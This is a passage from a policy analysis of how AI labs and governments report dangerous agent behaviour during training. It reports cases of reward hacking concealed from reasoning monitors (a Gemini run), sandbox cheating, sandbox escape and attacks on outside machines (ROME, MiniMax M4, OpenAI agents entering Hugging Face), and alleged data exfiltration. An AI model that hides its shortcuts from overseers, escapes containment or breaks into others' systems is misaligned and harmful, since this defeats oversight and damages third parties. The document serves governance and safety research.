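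AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that the Chinese commitments of December 2024 closely mirror the Seoul commitments, and Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, likewise sees Chinese and Western companies converging. Concordia AI notes, however, that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on thresholds for critical risks. This difference matters for reporting because crossing a threshold is a definite event that can oblige a company to act, while a general promise to manage risks well doesn't specify when a company must do anything in particular.

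### American promises and risk reports

In 2023 seven American companies told the White House that they would share information about safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. This promise fits dangerous behaviour in training better than anything in the Chinese pledges, because an agent that has unexpectedly learned to break out of its sandbox has an emergent capability in the ordinary sense. But the companies accepted no deadline for sharing this information and no penalty for failing to share it.

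It is also unclear how long the promise was meant to last. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023), companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. A company could now argue that California's SB 53 has replaced the promise, although the law's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower.

The newest American pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31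 January 2027.

None of these deadlines concerns incidents. An auditor with access to training logs might well find an incident, and would have less reason than the company to play it down. Whether the government would then hear of it depends on what the auditor is allowed to see and whom the auditor must tell. The January standards could specify both.

American labs also publish reports on the risks of their own models. In October 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's report, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version,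 METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers could correct for the omissions only because Anthropic had given them the missing examples. Someone who read only the public version would have had a higher opinion of the monitoring than METR did, even if every sentence in that version was true.

Some labs have also announced safety decisions about training. According to Liu Xiaojie's Yicai article *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to allow more time for safeguards. A regulator can learn from such announcements that a company saw a problem, but not necessarily what a model did.

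### How often Chinese companies publish safety results

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It found published safety test results that it could match to the specific model for only 3.6% of them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures, citing Reuters.

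| What the researchers found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

So 22 of the 31 models with results were released to the public before their test results were. Another 13 releases are in neither the first row nor the last, presumably because the company had disclosed something about safety but no result that the researchers could link to the model.

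The count covers only what companies have published, and they may have tested many of the other models privately. In China they often have to, because a provider applying to launch a public chatbot must submit a security assessment. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, cite a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had completed an internal evaluation of frontier risks without publishing the results. They also describe the Chinese authorities' caution as a reason for companies to keep risk information confidential. If that is right, the fact that a company has published nothing is poor evidence that it has told the government nothing.

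The percentages have other limits. Each release counts once, so a minor variant weighs as much as a flagship model. Each percentage also combines nearly six years of releases, starting in 2021, which could hide a recent improvement. At least six of the nine companies promised more transparency when they signed the December 2024 commitments, but the percentages do not show whether they published more afterwards.

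The count is only indirect evidence about dangerous behaviour in training, because a lab can publish a full set of test results without mentioning that an agent once attacked its servers. The count also leaves out models that a company never released. It still suggests that voluntary publication would be a weak way for the authorities to learn about incidents, since companies seldom publish even routine results.

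### What companies have disclosed about training

Google published an unusually precise example of case 1, in which a model cheats in training and hides it. Developers often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers to see whether it is taking shortcuts instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning as well, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning what it was doing.

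Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The first figure alone would have made the training appear to be working. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

No law clearly required Google to disclose the mistake. It had no known effect outside the company, and under SB 53 the model's concealment would be reportable only if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Yet the disclosure is more useful to other developers than most compulsory reports would be, because it gives the cause, the size of the effect and a mistake they can avoid. A report to California would need only a short description of the incident, and other labs would not see it.

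DeepSeek's paper on its sandbox platform gives the best-known Chinese examples of case 1, such as agents that searched for leftover answers. Another lab could use the descriptions to check its own sandboxes. A regulator would learn that agents at DeepSeek cheat, but would not be notified of any particular incident.

DeepSeek's first peer-reviewed account of its models' risks came out in *Nature* in September 2025. *DeepSeek Warns of AI Model ‘Jailbreak’ Risks* (tech360.tv, 2025) reports that the company used industry benchmarks and its own tests, and found open-source models especially easy to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safety rules). The paper was about R1, which had been downloadable since January. Peer review probably made the evaluation more reliable, but the warning came eight months after the model's release.

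A more serious Chinese disclosure came in December 2026, when MiniMax said that its new model M4 had shown several dangerous abilities during evaluations and reinforcement learning. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the model could combine several vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox, gain higher privileges on outside machines and attack the company's own infrastructure. In response, MiniMax strengthened its internal defences, held back some of M4's abilities from the public version and planned to offer them only to a small number of Chinese research institutions.

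This resembles the ROME incident, but the model has 2.7 trillion parameters, 90 times as many as ROME. It could also be an example of case 3, depending on who owned the outside machines, which Ma does not specify. It is also unclear whether the agents attacked on their own initiative or because a test had asked them to. An authority would need both facts to decide whether anyone had to report the event. Ma mentions no report to a regulator. The disclosure appeared beside claims that M4 could break modern encryption schemes and find unknown flaws in widely used software, so it served partly to show how capable the model was.

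### DeepSeek's risk policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on "systemic risk". According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), the policy covers risks throughout a model's life cycle, presumably including training. It focuses on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek also distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that tends to, and behaviour in training is some of the best evidence of that tendency.

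DeepSeek sorts its unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with other companies' models in each area of risk.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled services | Further analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards and approval by its ethics committee |
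| L3 | At or above the frontier | Evidence that the remaining risk is well short of the red lines, an internal record and the committee's approval |

Before DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, it tests the model without the filters that protect its own chatbot, because those filters do not come with the weights. This is a sensible precaution, and a model that had attacked servers in training might not be approved for release. But *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (Liu Xiaojie and Yicai Global, 2026) describes only evaluations, safeguards and internal approvals, and does not mention reporting to the authorities or to other labs.

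The ethics committee connects this voluntary policy with China's binding rules, since it would presumably also receive the reports of changed ethical risk that the research ethics measures require from project leaders. It has at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and invites outside experts when necessary. If all the permanent members are staff, occasional invitations might not satisfy the requirement for an outside member.

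A company that writes such a policy for itself can also change it. Liu Xiaojie doubts that companies will always apply their own rules strictly when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek may face this conflict whenever its committee considers delaying a model that competitors are about to match.

### Whether publication can replace a report

Unlike a report to a regulator, publication reaches other labs, including foreign ones, and lets outside researchers question the company's explanation. Another developer could, for example, copy the changes that ROME's team made to its training data.

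The main weakness of publication is delay. Researchers have to investigate, write and perhaps go through peer review, and companies may prefer to wait for a product launch. The ROME paper attracted wide attention only two months after it appeared, probably too late to help an outsider whose machine had been at risk. China's incident rules give a company four hours to report a large enough incident, because the authorities may still be able to limit the damage.

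A second weakness is that the authors decide what to include. ROME's researchers, for example, did not name the owner of the outside machine. A technical paper about training an agent does not need that detail, but an authority would need it first, to warn the owner. OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in in detail, but commented on the hijacked German wiki only after outside researchers had found it.

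No one has to read a paper, either. A report goes to an office whose staff are responsible for acting on it, whereas the passage on ROME's misconduct was a small part of a technical paper. The authorities could assign people to read every paper by a Chinese lab, and may already do so, but they would learn only what the labs had decided to publish.

How an incident becomes public depends largely on whether it affects somebody outside the company.

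| Case | Example | Who made it public | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cheating in training, no outside effect | Google's model hides its shortcuts | Google | October 2026 |
| 1. Cheating in training, no outside effect | Agents cheat on DeepSeek's training platform | DeepSeek | 2026, in a technical paper |
| 2. The ROME incident | ROME mines cryptocurrency and opens an outside connection | The research team | December 2025, in a technical paper |
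| 2 or 3, depending on who owned the outside machines | MiniMax's M4 escapes its sandbox | MiniMax | December 2026 |
| 3. A break-in by an agent in training | OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 and 21 July 2026, within about ten days |
| 4. The same conduct after release | A Qwen model allegedly tries to send data to a server in Beijing | Cohere, a competitor | October 2026 |

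In case 3, the victim may notice the break-in and publish first, as Hugging Face did. In case 4, competitors, customers and researchers can test the model themselves. In cases 1 and 2, people outside the company may have no way to notice anything, so the public and the authorities depend on the lab choosing to publish. If a lab found the same behaviour as ROME's team but wrote no paper about it, there would be no public record of it.

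## Whether near misses in training should be reportable

The case for making labs report near misses in training is that dangerous behaviour often appears there before it does harm, that the developer may be the only one to see it, that other labs and the authorities could use the information, and that companies won't volunteer enough of it. Each claim faces a serious objection. The objections don't defeat the case, but together they favour a narrow duty over a broad one.

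### Early warnings and the risk of too many reports

OpenAI's agents reached the internet more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, so reporting this promptly would have given officials time to ask questions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also cites three incidents at Anthropic, in which misconfigured test environments let models reach and affect outside systems.

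Other industries collect reports of near misses because near misses are far more common than accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI agents. Some dangerous abilities emerge only after release, so a reporting duty covering training could add to reporting after release but not replace it.

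The number of near misses is also the main practical objection to making them reportable. If agents cheated in one in 10,000 of the sandboxes that one unit of DeepSeek's platform runs, that unit alone would generate about 300 reports a day, and an official would have to search them for any incident as serious as ROME.

One answer is to require reports only for a few events that engineers can observe without judging the model's motives. These might include an agent connecting to an outside machine without permission, obtaining credentials that nobody gave it, or switching off monitoring. LawAI's near-miss proposal for California relies partly on such triggers. Under this rule, ROME's team would have had to report the outside connection, however little the mining cost, and OpenAI would have had to report the internet access in May. Labs would not have to report ordinary reward hacking.

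The rule would need careful wording, because companies exploit gaps in reporting rules. Wei and Heim describe American carmakers that responded to unclear rules on safety defects by denying that the defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problems investigators had identified. When some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. A rule on agents that "bypass" a firewall could have a similar gap, since a lab might say that its agent had only used a route the settings left open.

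A list of observable events would miss some important behaviour. Google's model learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them, and nothing left the sandbox. A regulator could ask for periodic totals of such cases instead of a report on each one.

### Whether a duty would discourage looking

China's inspection powers under Article 19 of the Interim Measures are a poor substitute for reports, because an official must already know what to ask for. But others besides the developer can sometimes detect dangerous behaviour. For example, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged ROME's traffic before the research team understood it.

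Aviation regulators benefit from this kind of overlap. Wei and Heim report that, in American data on collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% from other sources. Requiring cloud hosts as well as labs to report would make it riskier for either to stay silent. It would not help much where a lab owns its servers, and a host usually sees the traffic but not the agent's task or reasoning.

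A company that must report what it finds has a reason to publish less as well as to look less. ROME's team described the mining in some detail when no rule clearly required it to tell anyone. If the team had missed a reporting deadline, a company lawyer might well have removed the passage from the paper.

Aviation offers a partial solution. NASA runs the main confidential reporting system for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and has no power over airlines. It removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim found that researchers generally agree nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

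Yet the American railway regulator copied this model, again with NASA in charge, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought the system ineffective. Protection from penalties is therefore not enough if companies see no benefit in reporting. AI developers may be more like railways than airlines, because they compete fiercely and have almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes.

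In China, it would matter a great deal who received near-miss reports. The CAC's incident rules already offer some leniency for prompt reports, but the CAC also decides whether a lab's next chatbot can launch, and a lab may fear a delay more than a fine. Reporting would be safer for labs if the reports went to a body with no say over launches. The protection could cover the event but not its concealment, so that a lab would always do better by reporting. A separate duty to detect incidents, like the one LawAI proposes for California, would address labs that avoided looking for them.

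### Trade secrets and advantage for the state

A report is useful only if somebody can act on it. Another lab with the same sandbox software could close the route an agent had used, and the authorities could warn the owner of a machine the agent had reached. The World Internet Conference cites flaws in agent software as an example of a problem that can spread between systems faster than one company can follow.

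Companies may object that a full account of an escape would expose their training tasks, tools and methods. The concern is reasonable but manageable, because a first report needs little more than the time, what the agent did, which systems it affected and whether the lab has contained it. The authority could share the lesson with other labs without naming the source, and could keep the report out of public records, as California does.

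It is much harder to prevent a government from using the reports for its own advantage. Confidentiality protects a lab from its competitors but not from the state that receives the report. If an agent escaped through an unknown flaw, the state would learn from the report that the flaw exists and that the lab has a model able to find such flaws. Cary and Del Rosso warned that the Chinese state can use reported vulnerabilities for hacking, and any government with a hacking programme would have the same incentive.

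Wei and Heim make a distinction that could reduce this risk. They argue that information about security vulnerabilities is dangerous to share, while information about safety hazards is essential for learning. A near-miss report could therefore describe the agent's behaviour and leave out the technical details of the flaw. This would have a limited effect in China, because the supplier of a flawed product must report the flaw to MIIT anyway, but the near-miss report would not give the state any more information it could use.

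### Whether voluntary sharing is enough

Some Chinese labs, including ROME's team, DeepSeek and MiniMax, have volunteered striking accounts of misconduct by their models during training. One could argue that a legal duty to report would replace such accounts with official forms that give little detail.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any results from their risk evaluations. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety framework it had promised. Eight of the 20 signatories had not done so, so the failure is not limited to China.

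Compulsory reporting has worked for events that cause harm. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers' compulsory reports make up 90% of the American drug regulator's central database. Another study found that compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut complaints of identity theft by about 10%. But most industries rely on voluntary systems for near misses, so there is less evidence that compulsory reporting would work there.

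This points to a combination in which labs would have to send a short notice of the few observable events on the list and could report everything else through a protected voluntary channel. The railways' experience suggests that relying on the voluntary channel alone would be risky.

### The World Internet Conference study

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, which hosts the annual gathering in Wuzhen, published its study of how ready 24 countries were for the risks of advanced AI. The study used 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August. Its contributors include the Chinese state bodies CAICT and the China Internet Network Information Center, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, and foreign institutions such as the University of Cambridge. The writing group says its conclusions do not represent any institution's or country's position.

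One indicator in the World Internet Conference study covers incident reporting and the sharing of near misses. Researchers answered six yes-or-no questions about each country:

- whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents
- whether a law or formal rule requires reports
- whether reporting explicitly covers near misses, hazardous situations or early signs of major risks
- whether institutions formally pass information to each other or to the public
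- whether officials have published records of handling specific incidents since 2024
- whether officials have responded to the country's incidents in public databases.

In the detailed results, around a quarter of the countries, or about six, had "relatively stable arrangements". To qualify, a country needed an official channel, a legal duty and a record of handling at least one real incident. It did not need to cover near misses, and could reach even the top grade without doing so if officials had responded to incidents in public databases. Fewer than six countries may therefore require reports of near misses.

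The study charts each country's grades, but its text does not discuss China's grade on this indicator. A rule counts only if it specifically addresses AI, which excludes much of Chinese law, so the CAC's four-hour rule would not count towards China's grade. The duty to report illegal content under the Interim Measures could count as a legal reporting duty, although it has little to do with near misses. A country's grade is therefore a poor guide to whether a lab there must report an escaped agent.

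The study proposes common fields for incident reports, near-miss sharing and a clear boundary between confidential and public information. It also proposes specialist contact points in each country, criteria for escalating a case, response deadlines and joint exercises. The World Internet Conference suggests trying such procedures in controlled pilots first. These suggestions for cooperation would not by themselves oblige a lab to report anything, but they carry some weight in China. An institute under MIIT and several companies that would be subject to a reporting duty contributed to the study, which ranks incident reporting among the weakest areas.

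### Proposals for China's emergency system

China has a legal and administrative system for emergencies, and some researchers want to extend it to AI. Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at Chinese universities, point out that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. The Emergency Response Law requires everyone to report abnormal signs of an emergency but does not mention AI. The listing of AI security in the plan makes it easier to argue that a dangerous agent could be such a sign, but it does not settle how serious the danger must be.

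Their main proposal is that regulators should require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. Several American developers have written such policies, and some promise to tell the government when a model reaches a threshold. The proposal fits these policies and other measures into the four phases of China's emergency system.

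| Phase | Measures that bear on incidents in training |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards tied to thresholds; dedicated channels for developers to disclose incidents to the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous abilities; cloud companies and officials watch for AI systems copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Developers restrict access to the model, including inside the company, and report to regulators or the public |
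| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that do not assign blame; exercises based on past incidents and near misses |

Zhang and colleagues want the policies to be compulsory because companies can abandon voluntary ones. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

Unlike an incident report, a threshold test can reveal a dangerous ability before the model misuses it. But the proposal focuses on catastrophes that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. ROME's mining was far below that scale and might not have shown that the model had crossed any threshold. The disclosure channels could carry reports of smaller events, but only if a regulator specified which ones. Without such a list, companies would use near misses mainly for internal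 exercises.

### Warnings between Washington and Beijing

An agent that escapes from a Chinese lab and probes an American network could look like a state-sponsored attack, and the reverse is equally true. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy paper, recommends that the two governments notify each other of serious incidents partly to prevent such misunderstandings. A notice would be due within 48 hours if an AI system caused any of the following:

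- death or serious harm to more than one person
- losses of more than $200,000
- a serious breach of critical infrastructure, or its disruption for more than an hour.

The notice would describe the model, the failure, its impact and whether anyone had contained it. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, because the paper's premise is that the two governments distrust each other too much for anything stricter. The proposal's financial threshold is a little over a quarter of the CAC's, which is 5 million yuan (about $740,000). The proposal covers deployed systems and actual harm, so it would leave out near misses in training.

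The US and Chinese governments began to discuss the subject in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported the launch of an AI dialogue in May. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York and left chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

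The two governments reached agreement within a week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the parallel announcements by the White House and China's State Council. In both, the governments promise a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

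On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi were next due to meet in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. On the eve of the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had publicly explained how serious an incident must be, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

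The two governments have therefore agreed to create a channel, but in the public statements before Shenzhen, neither committed to report near misses or require anything of labs. Each government can also share only the incidents it knows about. The CAC's incident rules probably do not cover a break-in at an American company, so the Chinese government would have nothing to share unless the Chinese lab volunteered the information or the authorities found out some other way. The US federal government has a similar problem, because the reports that California requires go to a state office.
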